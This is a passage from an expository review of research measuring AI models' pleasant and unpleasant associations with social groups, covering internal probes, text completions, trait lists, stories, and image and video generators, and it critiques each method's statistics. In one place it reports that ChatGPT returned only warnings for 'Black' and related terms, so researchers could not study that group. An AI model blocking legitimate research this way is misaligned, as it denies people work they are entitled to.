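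Such experiments need controls, because a large enough change to a model's internal state in any direction will disturb the model. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds its direction by subtracting a model's average state for unpleasant passages from its average for pleasant ones, then removing any component along ten other directions. It adds or subtracts the result at the middle layer and compares the effects with those of other directions applied at the same strength.

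Models may represent pleasantness and unpleasantness in different layers. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) copied hidden states from one run of a model into another to see which layers carried the valence of a sentence. Bad outcomes registered in the early layers and good ones mainly in the middle to late layers. Most tests of social groups use a single layer, often the last. If Venkatesh's result also holds for social groups, such a test could misjudge the balance of pleasant and unpleasant associations in the model.

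Models also seem to store valence redundantly. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using a model's internal numbers. Given one review of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 90.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the valence direction and retrained the classifier, it was correct 90.7% of the time. The drop was tiny, though larger than removing random directions would cause. Deleting a model's valence direction to remove its valence bias would therefore probably leave nearly all of the valence information in place.

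*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares social groups, unlike the previous six studies. It uses the 12 pairs and the support vector classifier from the 2023 study. The researchers tested four small open models from 2024: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Positions along the valence direction correlated with human ratings at 0.75 to 0.87, so the method also works on chat models. The researchers gave each model a description of a person and asked whether it fitted common expectations, contradicted them or could not be evaluated. They then asked the model to check its understanding for stereotypes and showed it the description again.

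After this request, the variance in the valence of "person" across the descriptions fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model. Bias may not have fallen as much, because the variance includes the harmless difference between "smart" and "stupid". The variance also fell by about 69% when the request gave the model no explicit guidance, so part of the fall may come from processing the same sentence a second time, after a long preamble, rather than from any reconsideration of social groups.

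Zhang and colleagues also report that reflection made some biases worse in all four models. This finding calls for the same caution as the overall reduction, because they measure each bias by dividing the gap between two groups by the standard deviation. If the variance falls by 75%, the standard deviation halves, for example from 2.0 to 1.0. If the gap also shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, the effect size rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the bias appears to have grown even though the gap is smaller.

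The models' answers are better evidence that reflection works unevenly, because the choice of denominator can't explain the difference between groups. Llama 3 first judged that many of the descriptions contradicted common expectations. On reflection, it changed 86.5% of these answers to "cannot be evaluated" when the person was heterosexual, but only 48.1% when the person was homosexual.

All of these tests require access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not release. Some sell embeddings, but these come from separate models built for tasks such as search. The companies could run the tests themselves, but everyone else has to rely on open models, whose training data and safety training may differ, or examine the text, images and decisions that closed models produce.

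## Tests of the text models write about groups

Anyone who can prompt a chatbot can test what it writes about social groups, without access to its files. Researchers have the model write about several groups under the same conditions, then score how favourably it portrays each one. The results depend so heavily on the prompt and scoring method that a model can seem hostile to a group on one test and favourable to it on another.

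### Tone and regard

The simplest approach is to give a model the start of a sentence about each group, such as "The gay person was known for", and use a program to score the sentiment of what the model writes next. But the tone of a sentence may have little to do with the person in it. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, therefore measured regard, which is how favourably a text leads readers to see the group it mentions. Sentiment and regard can be opposites, as in two of their examples, where XYZ stands for any group:

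| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five that invited a description ("was known for") and five that invited an occupation ("worked as"). They used a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person as the subject, and had two language models complete the sentences. Three people then rated each of 360 completions for sentiment and regard. The researchers replaced the group with XYZ so that the raters' feelings about the group could not affect their answers.

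People's ratings of sentiment and regard had a correlation of 0.95 for descriptions. For occupations the correlation was 0.70, because a sentence about a job can be neutral in tone even if people look down on the job. VADER, a program that scores sentiment by fixed rules, matched people's ratings of regard less closely than their sentiment ratings did, with correlations of 0.69 for descriptions and 0.54 for occupations. VADER and another popular program both rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

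Replacing the group with XYZ can hide some insults, because whether a word is insulting can depend on whom it describes. "Articulate" is a compliment to most politicians, but many Black Americans hear it as surprise that they speak well. Raters who see only XYZ would score it as praise in both cases.

The researchers used the ratings to train a program that scores regard automatically. It agreed with people about 78% of the time on a test of only 30 sentences. They then used it to score text from GPT-2, with 500 completions for each group and type of opening. GPT-2 wrote more negative text about Black people than about White people, and about gay people than about straight people, whichever type of opening it received. For gender, the result depended on the opening, so testing only one type would have led to the wrong conclusion. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men in descriptions and about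 women in occupations, the latter partly because it often made women prostitutes.

A score also needs a baseline. Sheng and colleagues compared groups with each other, which treats equal regard as the ideal. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) instead compared the sentiment of models' completions with that of Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, 12.6% of the text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was negative, the highest share for any ethnic group, and text about men was negative more often than text about women (4.4% against 2.9%). Models often softened the tone where Wikipedia was most negative. Most models also wrote more positively than Wikipedia about both men and women, and the shift was often larger for women. These figures measure tone, so they don't show that Wikipedia's editors are hostile to Hispanic people or men.

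### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Most tests name particular groups, but Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested for a more general tendency to praise "us" and disparage "them". They had 77 models write at least 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and used a program to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They called it ingroup solidarity when "We are" sentences were positive more often than "They are" sentences, and outgroup hostility when "They are" sentences were negative more often.

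The researchers compared odds, the probability of something happening divided by the probability of it not happening. Across the 56 models that could simply continue the words "We are" or "They are", the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". A 93% increase in odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability. For example, if 40% of "They are" sentences were positive, the odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Raising them by 93% gives 1.29, so 56% of "We are" sentences would be positive.

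Hu and colleagues posted an earlier version in 2023 that covered 51 models and had similar results (97% and 108%). The table shows odds ratios from the published version, where 1 means no difference between "we" and "they".

| Source of the sentences | Positive after "We are" | Negative after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Models continuing the two words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Web text used to train models | 1.68 | 1.70 |
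| Models' replies in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users' messages in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Most models were about as biased as the web text. To test whether training data causes the bias, Hu and colleagues further trained three families of small models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio for positive sentences about "us" rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the ratio for negative sentences about "them" rose from 1.83 to 6.50. They then retrained the smallest GPT-2 on these posts after removing every positive sentence about "us" and every negative one about "them". Its biases ended up near or below their original level. This is unusually good evidence about where valence in a model's writing comes from, because the researchers changed the data directly and measured the result. But they changed only the last stage of training, and the model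 they used for the removals was very small even by 2019 standards.

It is less clear that the test measures attitudes to groups. The label "negative" describes the tone of the sentence, as in the work that Sheng and colleagues criticised. The program gave that label to one model's completion, "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience this has caused", although this apology to customers shows no hostility to anyone. "They" may refer to shoes or taxes rather than people. Many of the web's "We are" sentences probably come from companies advertising themselves, so a model could learn the pattern from marketing without learning anything about rival groups. The partisan posts provide more convincing evidence of attitudes to groups. After training on Republican posts, GPT-2 generated text saying that "they" were evil Democrats who had failed America.

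Models trained further to follow instructions or to please users showed less bias, and Hu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback reduces it. However, many of these models couldn't continue a two-word prompt, so they received a longer one that began with a random sentence from the web. Part of the difference may therefore come from the prompt. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, the longer prompt reduced both biases in one model and increased both in another. All 77 models are now old, as are those in the real conversations, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

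### Word association networks

Sentence completions are hard to compare with people's attitudes because people rarely complete sentences about "them". Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, used a task that people and models can do in the same way, and scored valence separately from stereotypes.

The study began with existing data on free association. In the human data, people saw a cue word and gave the first three words that came to mind. One hundred people responded to each of about 12,000 cues, producing some three million responses. Abramski's team had earlier given Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku the same cues, 100 times each.

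Abramski and colleagues turned each set of answers into a network in which every word is a point and a line joins each cue to its responses. The line's weight is the number of times that response occurred, so if 20 people answered "dog" with "cat", the line has a weight of 20. They removed responses that occurred only once and words missing from a large dictionary database. The human network had 24,308 words, with about 26 connections each. Haiku's had 15,596 words and about 8 connections each, because its answers varied less.

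Next they measured how closely each group is connected to every other word. They placed "activation" on the group's name and let it spread. At each step a word keeps half of its activation and the rest goes to its neighbours in proportion to the weights. Suppose "Muslim" starts with 100 units and has only two neighbours, "mosque" (weight 30) and "prayer" (weight 20). After one step "Muslim" has 50 units, "mosque" 30 and "prayer" 20. The neighbours then pass on half of theirs, some of it back to "Muslim". After a fixed number of steps, the words with the most activation are those most closely associated with the group. The researchers rescaled the results so that very common words, which collect activation from many other words, would not dominate.

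To score valence, they took ratings of thousands of words from an earlier version of Mohammad's list and fitted a line for each group:

valence of a word = a + b × the word's activation

If pleasant words tend to have more activation, b is positive, and if unpleasant words do, b is negative. The measure uses every rated word in the network, so there is no need to choose 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant ones. Each group's result is relative to those of the other groups in its set, as in the IAT.

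| Groups | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Buddhist and Christian pleasant, Jewish neutral, Muslim and atheist unpleasant | Muslim more pleasant than Christian | Muslim more pleasant than Christian | Christian pleasant, Muslim more pleasant than for people |
| Ethnicity | European most pleasant, African least | African unpleasant, European not the most pleasant | African unpleasant, European not the most pleasant | African unpleasant, European not the most pleasant |
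| Sexual orientation | Almost no difference | Significant differences | Gay and lesbian pleasant, bisexual unpleasant | Significant differences |

The models therefore reproduced the familiar human bias against "African" but reversed the one against "Muslim". They were more biased than people about religion and sexual orientation, but people were at least as biased as the models about ethnicity.

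To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers measured how much activation from pairs of words such as "woman" and "man" reached 25 adjectives stereotypically applied to women, such as "nurturing", and 25 applied to men, such as "forceful". People showed the strongest gender stereotypes and Mistral the weakest. Stereotypes about women were stronger than those about men in Mistral and Haiku, but weaker in Llama 3.

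Abramski and colleagues scored stereotypes only for gender, and valence only for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. People had the strongest stereotypes but not always the strongest valence bias, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of bias diverge, because they were measured on different groups. A model with weak stereotypes about women and strong valence bias about religion may just be more biased about religion than about gender. Scoring both kinds of bias for the same groups would settle this, and the existing networks would allow it.

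Another difficulty is that some words for groups have other meanings. The researchers avoided "black" and "white" because both are also colours, but they used "straight", which also describes roads and hair. Unpleasant associations with "African" might also partly reflect sympathy, as they might in the race IAT.

The choice of rescaling method can also affect the results. In a third test, Abramski and colleagues measured links between the two main American political parties and eight emotions. With one standard method, people associated anger, disgust, fear and sadness more with Republicans, while Llama 3 associated them more with Democrats. With another standard method, people associated all eight emotions, including joy, more with Republicans. The researchers chose the first method because its results agreed better with a theory in which joy and sadness are opposites. That choice is reasonable,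 but it means the results no longer independently support the theory, and the findings about parties are fragile because they depend on the method. Both methods gave similar patterns for valence and gender stereotypes.

### Lists of traits

Another way to test a chatbot is to ask it directly for a group's stereotypes. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would think describe each of 87 groups, including nurses, immigrants and goths. They used up to 1,366 terms for these groups, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for the rich, and sorted the answers by topic using dictionaries of words that earlier research had linked to each one.

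Warmth and competence, the dimensions of the stereotype content model, covered only 54% to 63% of the answers. Adding topics such as health, appearance, emotion, religious and political beliefs, and social status raised coverage to between 88% and 94%. The researchers also scored the valence of the traits from −1 to 1. They separately asked each model to rate how American society views each group, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively), and checked how well the traits predicted this rating.

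| Model | Average valence of traits | Variation in overall ratings explained by valence of traits | Explained after adding topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.19 | 24% | 53% |
| Mixtral | 0.26 | 28% | 43% |
| Llama 3 | −0.03 | 29% | 34% |

The valence of the traits a model lists is thus only a moderate guide to its overall rating of a group. What the traits are about also matters. Some of the improvement is automatic, since adding predictors to a statistical model of this kind nearly always explains more variation, though Nicolas and Caliskan used a method that limits this. For Llama 3, they had to take the overall ratings from the chat version because the base version, which was not trained as a chatbot, mostly failed to answer.

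ChatGPT and Mixtral described social groups with more pleasant traits than people did. The gap was largest for health, where the average valence was −0.31 in people's answers and 0.18 in ChatGPT's. The base version of Llama 3 was neutral on average. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that safety training made the two chatbots more positive. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their developers, data and prompts. Although the chatbots were positive on average, they gave poor people less pleasant traits than rich people on most topics.

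The same researchers looked more closely at warmth and competence in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024). Direction is whether a group's traits on a topic are high or low, such as clever or stupid for competence. Representativeness is the share of a group's traits that concern that topic. Suppose a model lists 50 traits for engineers, of which 20 describe high competence and 5 low competence. The direction is (20 − 5)/25, or 0.6, and the representativeness is 25/50, or 0.5. If 8 of the 50 traits it lists for musicians describe high competence and 2 low competence, the direction is again 0.6 but the representativeness is only 0.2. In ChatGPT's actual results, engineers and musicians had almost the same direction for competence, but competence made up more of the traits listed for engineers.

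Direction explained only about 5% of the differences in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence, so testing one gives little information about the other. Nicolas and Caliskan then used both direction and representativeness to predict the overall evaluations of the groups by ChatGPT and SBERT, an older model that produces sentence embeddings.

| Predictors | Variation explained, ChatGPT | Variation explained, SBERT |
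|---|---|---|
| Direction of warmth and competence | 14% | 11% |
| Direction and representativeness | 20% | 16% |
| The same, with interactions between them | 32% | 34% |

An interaction means that the effect of direction depends on representativeness. Whether a group seemed competent clearly affected its overall evaluation when competence made up a lot of ChatGPT's description of the group, but hardly affected it when competence made up little.

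This finding may have a simpler description. Direction multiplied by representativeness equals the number of high traits minus the number of low ones, divided by the total number of traits listed. For the engineers, this is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or (20 − 5)/50. The interaction may therefore mostly show that a group's overall rating depends on how many good and bad traits the model lists for it. Direction is also a very noisy measurement when a topic accounts for only two or three traits, which would weaken its effect in any case. Either way, anyone testing a model should read a score for how competent a group seems alongside how often competence comes up.

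Both studies asked the models what most Americans believe, so a model that lists unpleasant traits for welfare recipients may be accurately describing other people's prejudice. Nicolas and Caliskan report that a more direct question gave similar results in the second study, but the answers can't show how a model would write about a welfare recipient when nobody had asked for stereotypes. Safety training can also keep a model from answering. ChatGPT returned only warnings for "Black" and related terms, so the researchers had to leave out the group that research on American prejudice has studied most.

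*Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* collected more than 30,000 descriptions of 240 Chinese social groups from two chatbots, Ernie and Qwen, and from the search engine Baidu's suggestions. The chatbots' descriptions were far more varied than Baidu's, which suggests that a language model that has learned clichés about a group can still describe it in other ways.

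### Stories

In 2024 Evan Shieh and colleagues asked five chatbots for stories, as an ordinary user might, without specifying the characters' race, gender or sexuality. In some prompts one character had more power than another, as when a star student helps a struggling one. The chatbots cast characters from minorities in the weaker role far more often than in the stronger one. A sentiment score could easily miss this pattern, because a story can describe the struggling student kindly throughout.

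The largest test of recent models is *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026). It covers 23 models, many from late 2025 or early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as having a low income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 prompts. Each model wrote a story of about 200 words for each prompt in each of ten languages, for a total of about 650,000 stories across all models. Three language models then read each story and recorded other details about the character, such as religion and housing.

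The researchers looked for details that appeared unusually often with the fact in the prompt. Their measure is called lift:

lift = share of characters with the detail, given the fact / share of all characters with the detail

The lift between high income and being Jewish was 3.5, so if 2% of all the main characters were Jewish, about 7% of the rich ones would be. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

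Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge which associations were harmful, rather than deciding themselves. About eight people rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. The table gives some examples with their average ratings.

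| Fact in the prompt | Detail the models added | Models (of 23) | Lift | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Lives in the country | Retired | 6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

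Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, so training data or methods that the companies have in common probably explain many of them. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Yet models of this generation do almost perfectly on older tests of whether they can recognise stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of this kind.

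Some associations in the harmful category are less alarming than the label suggests. The link between living in the country and being retired has an average rating of 2.9, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. This can happen when raters disagree. If five out of eight give a 4 and three give a 1, the median is 4 and the average is 2.9. The threshold requires only a small majority, although Le Jeune and colleagues describe it as conservative.

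*StereoTales* also doesn't measure valence. It would record the same details about a poor woman with little schooling whether the story made her its heroine or portrayed her with contempt throughout. The ratings show that an association can be harmful without being unpleasant. Raters thought that constantly giving non-binary characters jobs in the arts and Jewish characters jobs in finance would reinforce harmful stereotypes, though neither kind of work is unpleasant. Because the researchers have released the stories, others could score them for regard and find out how often harmful associations and hostile portrayals occur together.

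The harmful associations a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt, and about half appeared in no more than two languages. In English, for example, models tended to give Latin American immigrants less education. Models generally produced more harmful associations about groups that are vulnerable minorities where the language is spoken, and fewer about the majority. Christians were an exception, as models wrote more harmful associations about them in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian. This may be because "Christian" in an English prompt led models to imagine a working-class Latin American immigrant. If so, the apparent religious bias is really about class and nationality. Pairwise associations and most other tests in this area can't separate these explanations.

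Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the 23 models to rate how harmful the associations were. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. Models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income, education and immigration as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. Almost 90% of the human raters were White and all lived in one country, so their ratings may not match those of the people the stereotypes concern.

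Le Jeune and colleagues found that individual models agreed with the human panel on whether an association was harmful or harmless between 61% and 85% of the time. This is weaker evidence that models recognise harm than the correlation is, because the panel rated only about 15% of the associations as harmful, so a model that called everything harmless would have agreed about 85% of the time. The correlation suggests that models recognise harm moderately well. Even so, every model wrote stories with associations that it rated as harmful itself.

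Specific instructions to avoid stereotypical depictions tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but more general requests for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### When the bias is reversed

Several of these tests suggest that chatbots favour some groups that people tend to look down on, which is still valence bias. Mistral and Llama 3 associated "Muslim" with more pleasant words than "Christian", and Llama 3 had pleasant associations with "gay" and "lesbian". *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examined decisions about candidates, and every gender or race bias it detected favoured women or minorities.

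One explanation is overcorrection. Developers reward models for avoiding insults to marginalised groups, and a model might learn to praise these groups instead of treating everyone alike. Abramski and colleagues think this may explain their results, but they didn't test any model before and after such training. The pleasant associations with "Muslim" could also come from religious words, such as "peace" or "faith", that a model produces more readily than people do. The best test would compare a base model with the chatbot built from it, using the same groups and prompts. Hu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but only for "we" and "they". Overcorrection can't fully explain the results, because the same three models still had unpleasant associations with "African".

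The direction of a bias can depend on how the test identifies a group. A prompt may state that someone is Black or only give a name that is common among Black people. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* by asking four models to invent profiles of people. Command R+ made the person a conservative 60% of the time when the prompt stated that the person was White, but 14% of the time when it gave only a name that suggested this. The result concerns politics rather than valence, but it shows that models can describe the same group very differently depending on whether the prompt uses a label or a name.

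If safety training mostly teaches models to be careful with explicit labels, bias should be easier to find when a prompt only hints at the group. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models showed more bias in their reactions to African American dialect than in what they wrote about Black people. Bai and colleagues found biased associations in models that seemed unbiased when asked directly. A test that uses only labels could therefore show a chatbot favouring a group even if it treats members of that group worse in ordinary conversation, where people seldom mention their race.

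Names can also cause problems, because a few unusual ones can determine the result. In the study by Wang and colleagues, some names were meant to suggest that a person was White. GPT-4o mini made 80% of these people Jewish and only 4% Christian. Those shares are very far from the American population's, and they may reflect the particular names on the list more than the model's associations with White people.

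Pleasant text can also be unhelpful to the person it describes. In research cited by Wang and colleagues, Wan and colleagues found that AI-written reference letters for men more often mentioned leadership and ability, while those for women more often described personal and communal qualities. A program that scores sentiment or regard might rate the women's letters at least as highly as the men's, but an employer looking for a manager would probably choose one of the men.

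## Tests of the images models make and judge

An image generator might portray one group more favorably than another, for example by drawing the first smiling in sunlit kitchens and the second scowling in alleys. Programs that score the tone of text cannot detect this difference, so researchers have developed other tests for images. Most of these either compare pictures with each other or count who appears in them.

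### The Text-to-Image Association Test

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, introduced the Text-to-Image Association Test, which applies the idea of the IAT to image generators. Suppose researchers want to compare straight and gay people. They first generate plain pictures from phrases such as "gay man" or "straight family". Then they add a pleasant word, such as "love" or "sunrise", or an unpleasant one, such as "filth" or "grief", and generate more pictures. The image encoder from CLIP turns every picture into an embedding. Each plain picture x gets a score:

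A(x) = average cos(x, pleasant pictures) − average cos(x, unpleasant pictures)

The pleasant and unpleasant pictures come from phrases about the same group, gay or straight, as the person in x. The difference between the two groups' average scores gives an effect size, d, much as in the WEAT.

For example, plain pictures of straight people might have an average similarity of 0.80 to the pleasant versions and 0.75 to the unpleasant ones, for a score of 0.05. If the averages for gay people were 0.78 and 0.76, their score would be 0.02. Like an IAT score, the gap of 0.03 is only relative. It favours straight people even though both groups' plain pictures look more like the pleasant versions than the unpleasant ones.

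Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, using ten pictures for each prompt. The table shows their six valence tests. A positive d means the first group's plain pictures were relatively closer to pleasantness.

| First group | Second group | Difference in scores | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 0.033 | 1.492 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 0.015 | 0.528 | 0.118 |
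| Straight | Gay | 0.033 | 1.113 | 0.003 |
| European American names | African American names | 0.011 | 0.323 | 0.270 |
| Light skin | Dark skin | −0.025 | −1.237 | 0.019 |
| Judaism | Christianity | −0.003 | −0.099 | 0.442 |

The bias in favour of straight people is large and resembles human IAT results. European American names were favoured over African American names, as they usually are in human tests, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The skin colour result is the reverse of the usual human one, since the generator's plain pictures of dark-skinned people were relatively more pleasant.

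The researchers also ran two tests of gender stereotypes, for eight tests in all. If the generator had no biases and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A common precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The p-value for straight and gay people is below this stricter threshold, but the p-value for skin colour is not.

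Even if the reversal is real, it may be weak evidence about associations with Black and White people. Writers seldom call a White person "light-skinned", and often use the term to distinguish among people of colour. Wang and colleagues describe the test as a comparison within the same racial group.

The null results are also weak evidence. The permutation test sensibly shuffles prompts instead of single pictures, since pictures from the same prompt tend to look alike, but this leaves few independent items to compare. The religion test has only four words for each religion, including "synagogue", "torah", "church" and "bible", so many of its pictures probably show buildings and books. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a score near zero on this test about how the generator portrays Jews and Christians.

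### What people saw in the pictures

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues had three students look at 20 plain pictures from each set and choose the attribute that fitted each one better. The students judged 100% of the flowers and 15% of the insects to be pleasant, compared with 90% of the musical instruments and 5% of the weapons. The gap was 85 percentage points in both cases, but the automatic test gave a d of 1.492 for flowers and insects and a non-significant 0.528 for instruments and weapons. Since the test can miss most of a difference this large, its failure to find a clear difference between names is weak evidence that there is none.

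The rankings from the students' choices and the automatic scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.55, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), which means they agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs. The rankings covered flowers, insects, instruments, weapons and the four topics in the gender tests, but not the valence of any social group. The study's most important result is that Stable Diffusion's pictures of gay people score as less pleasant than its pictures of straight people, so nobody checked that result against people's judgments.

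Three students are also too few for a subtle judgment. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, used twelve raters for each of 100 sets of images. The raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.65, even when some images were designed to be stereotypical and others to contradict the stereotype.

### The choice of comparison pictures

Comparing pictures of a group only with each other can hide a bias. If a generator draws the people of some country in ruined streets whatever the prompt, the pictures from plain, pleasant and unpleasant prompts will all look similar, and the group will score close to zero. A group could also get a low score because the generator tends to ignore words added to prompts about that group. Some of the unpleasant words, such as "bomb" and "jail", are likely to add objects to a picture without changing how the person looks.

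However, the method has the advantage of reducing the effect of biases in the encoder. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, found such biases in CLIP using 18,000 artificial portraits. Each face appeared as a man and a woman of each of three races, with further versions that varied only the age, smile, lighting or angle of the head. The researchers compared the portraits' embeddings with those of phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person".

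Race, gender and age all affected the results, and Black women had the most extreme scores. Smiling mattered more than age, and lighting mattered about as much as age.

The Text-to-Image Association Test uses CLIP to measure how similar a portrait is to pleasant and unpleasant pictures of the same group, then subtracts one similarity from the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may add biases of its own. If CLIP shifts every portrait of a Black woman in the same direction, the shift will affect both similarities, so most of it should cancel out in the subtraction. But if CLIP responds differently to the same smile on people from different groups, that bias won't cancel out.

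Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, tested OpenAI's video generator Sora by comparing every group with the same pleasant and unpleasant videos. For each group, they generated 30 five-second videos of a face on a grey background. They generated the pleasant videos from words such as "friend" and "heaven", and the unpleasant ones from words such as "filth" and "murder". They then used CLIP to produce an embedding for each of 20 frames from each video, and averaged the 20 embeddings.

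| More pleasant | Less pleasant | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

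Unlike the earlier test, this one clearly separated instruments from weapons. It also found a large racial gap among men but no significant gap among women, a difference that a test of race alone would have missed. The preference for women over men matches what psychologists usually find in people.

The method's scores correlated at 0.91 with human valence ratings across ten categories from a standard set of pictures. People also checked its results for occupations and awards. But people were not asked in either check whether the videos of Black men looked less pleasant than those of White men.

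The shared comparison videos also make the score hard to interpret. If Sora's videos of "friend" and "love" mostly show White women, any White woman's face will resemble them, whatever her expression. That would still be a valence bias, because Sora would be using White women to depict pleasant things, but the score doesn't distinguish it from drawing Black men with hostile faces.

Sun and colleagues found another case in which irrelevant features distorted the scores. For each of three occupations, including doctor and engineer, people judged that more than 27 of the 30 videos showed men. The embedding test found only a small to medium association with men (d below 0.5), which the researchers attribute to work clothes obscuring the association.

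### Drawing an ugly person

Other researchers specify something pleasant or unpleasant in the prompt and see which groups the generator draws. Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Draw an Ugly Person*, repeatedly asked ChatGPT for words associated with "ugly" and kept the 13 it gave most often, including "cruel", "dishonest" and "asymmetrical". For each word, they used three prompts, which asked for a person with the trait, a person with the opposite trait, and a person with the trait "within the context of ugliness". ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Midjourney each drew four images per prompt, for a total of 624.

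When the prompt mentioned only an unpleasant trait, 14 of the 208 images showed people of colour, and most of the people whose gender was clear were men. When the prompt also mentioned ugliness, the people tended to be older, and every person drawn as cruel, intolerant or selfish was White. The opposite traits produced mostly young adults, more women and more people of colour, although White people were still the majority for about half of the words.

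Kwon and colleagues suggest two explanations. White men may be overrepresented in the training data, or developers may have trained the models so hard to avoid insulting minorities that the models give unpleasant traits to the majority instead. The second explanation could account for why the pleasant traits produced a more diverse set of people, which overrepresentation alone can't easily explain. It would also fit the signs that chatbots write favourably about some groups that people tend to look down on.

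But the study had no neutral prompt, such as "draw a person", so there is no way to tell whether unpleasant words made the people Whiter than usual or pleasant words made them less White. Overcorrection also isn't needed to explain the results for age and gender, which match people's usual preferences. The four researchers judged race, age and gender themselves, by eye, so their expectations could have affected the results.

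### Angry, sad and happy faces

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) included a neutral prompt, which *Draw an Ugly Person* lacked. They asked eight open models, four Western and four Chinese, for "a photorealistic portrait" of a person. Six prompts described the person as happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful, and the seventh named no emotion. Each model made 1,000 faces per prompt, for a total of 56,000. Image classifiers then estimated the gender, race, age and attractiveness of each face.

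The researchers measured how much an emotion changed who appeared by adding up the size of the change in each category's share and halving the total. If men went from 60% to 90% of faces and women from 40% to 10%, the shift would be (0.3 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3. The table shows the average shift across gender, race and age.

| Emotion in the prompt | Average shift from the neutral prompt | Faces classed as low in attractiveness |
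|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.4% |
| Happy | 0.17 | 4.3% |
| Sad | 0.24 | 20.6% |
| Surprised | 0.27 | 20.4% |
| Fearful | 0.31 | 27.2% |
| Disgusted | 0.38 | 46.0% |
| Angry | 0.48 | 17.3% |

All four unpleasant emotions raised the shares of male, White and older faces. With "disgusted" in the prompt, the share of White faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4%, and the share of Asian faces fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. With "angry", the share of faces aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%.

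This pattern differs in part from human stereotypes. People tend to associate anger with men but sadness and fear with women. In the generated faces, sadness and fear also increased the share of men, from about 58% to about 74% for sadness and 73% for fear. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models mainly link groups with good or bad feelings in general, without the finer distinctions people make.

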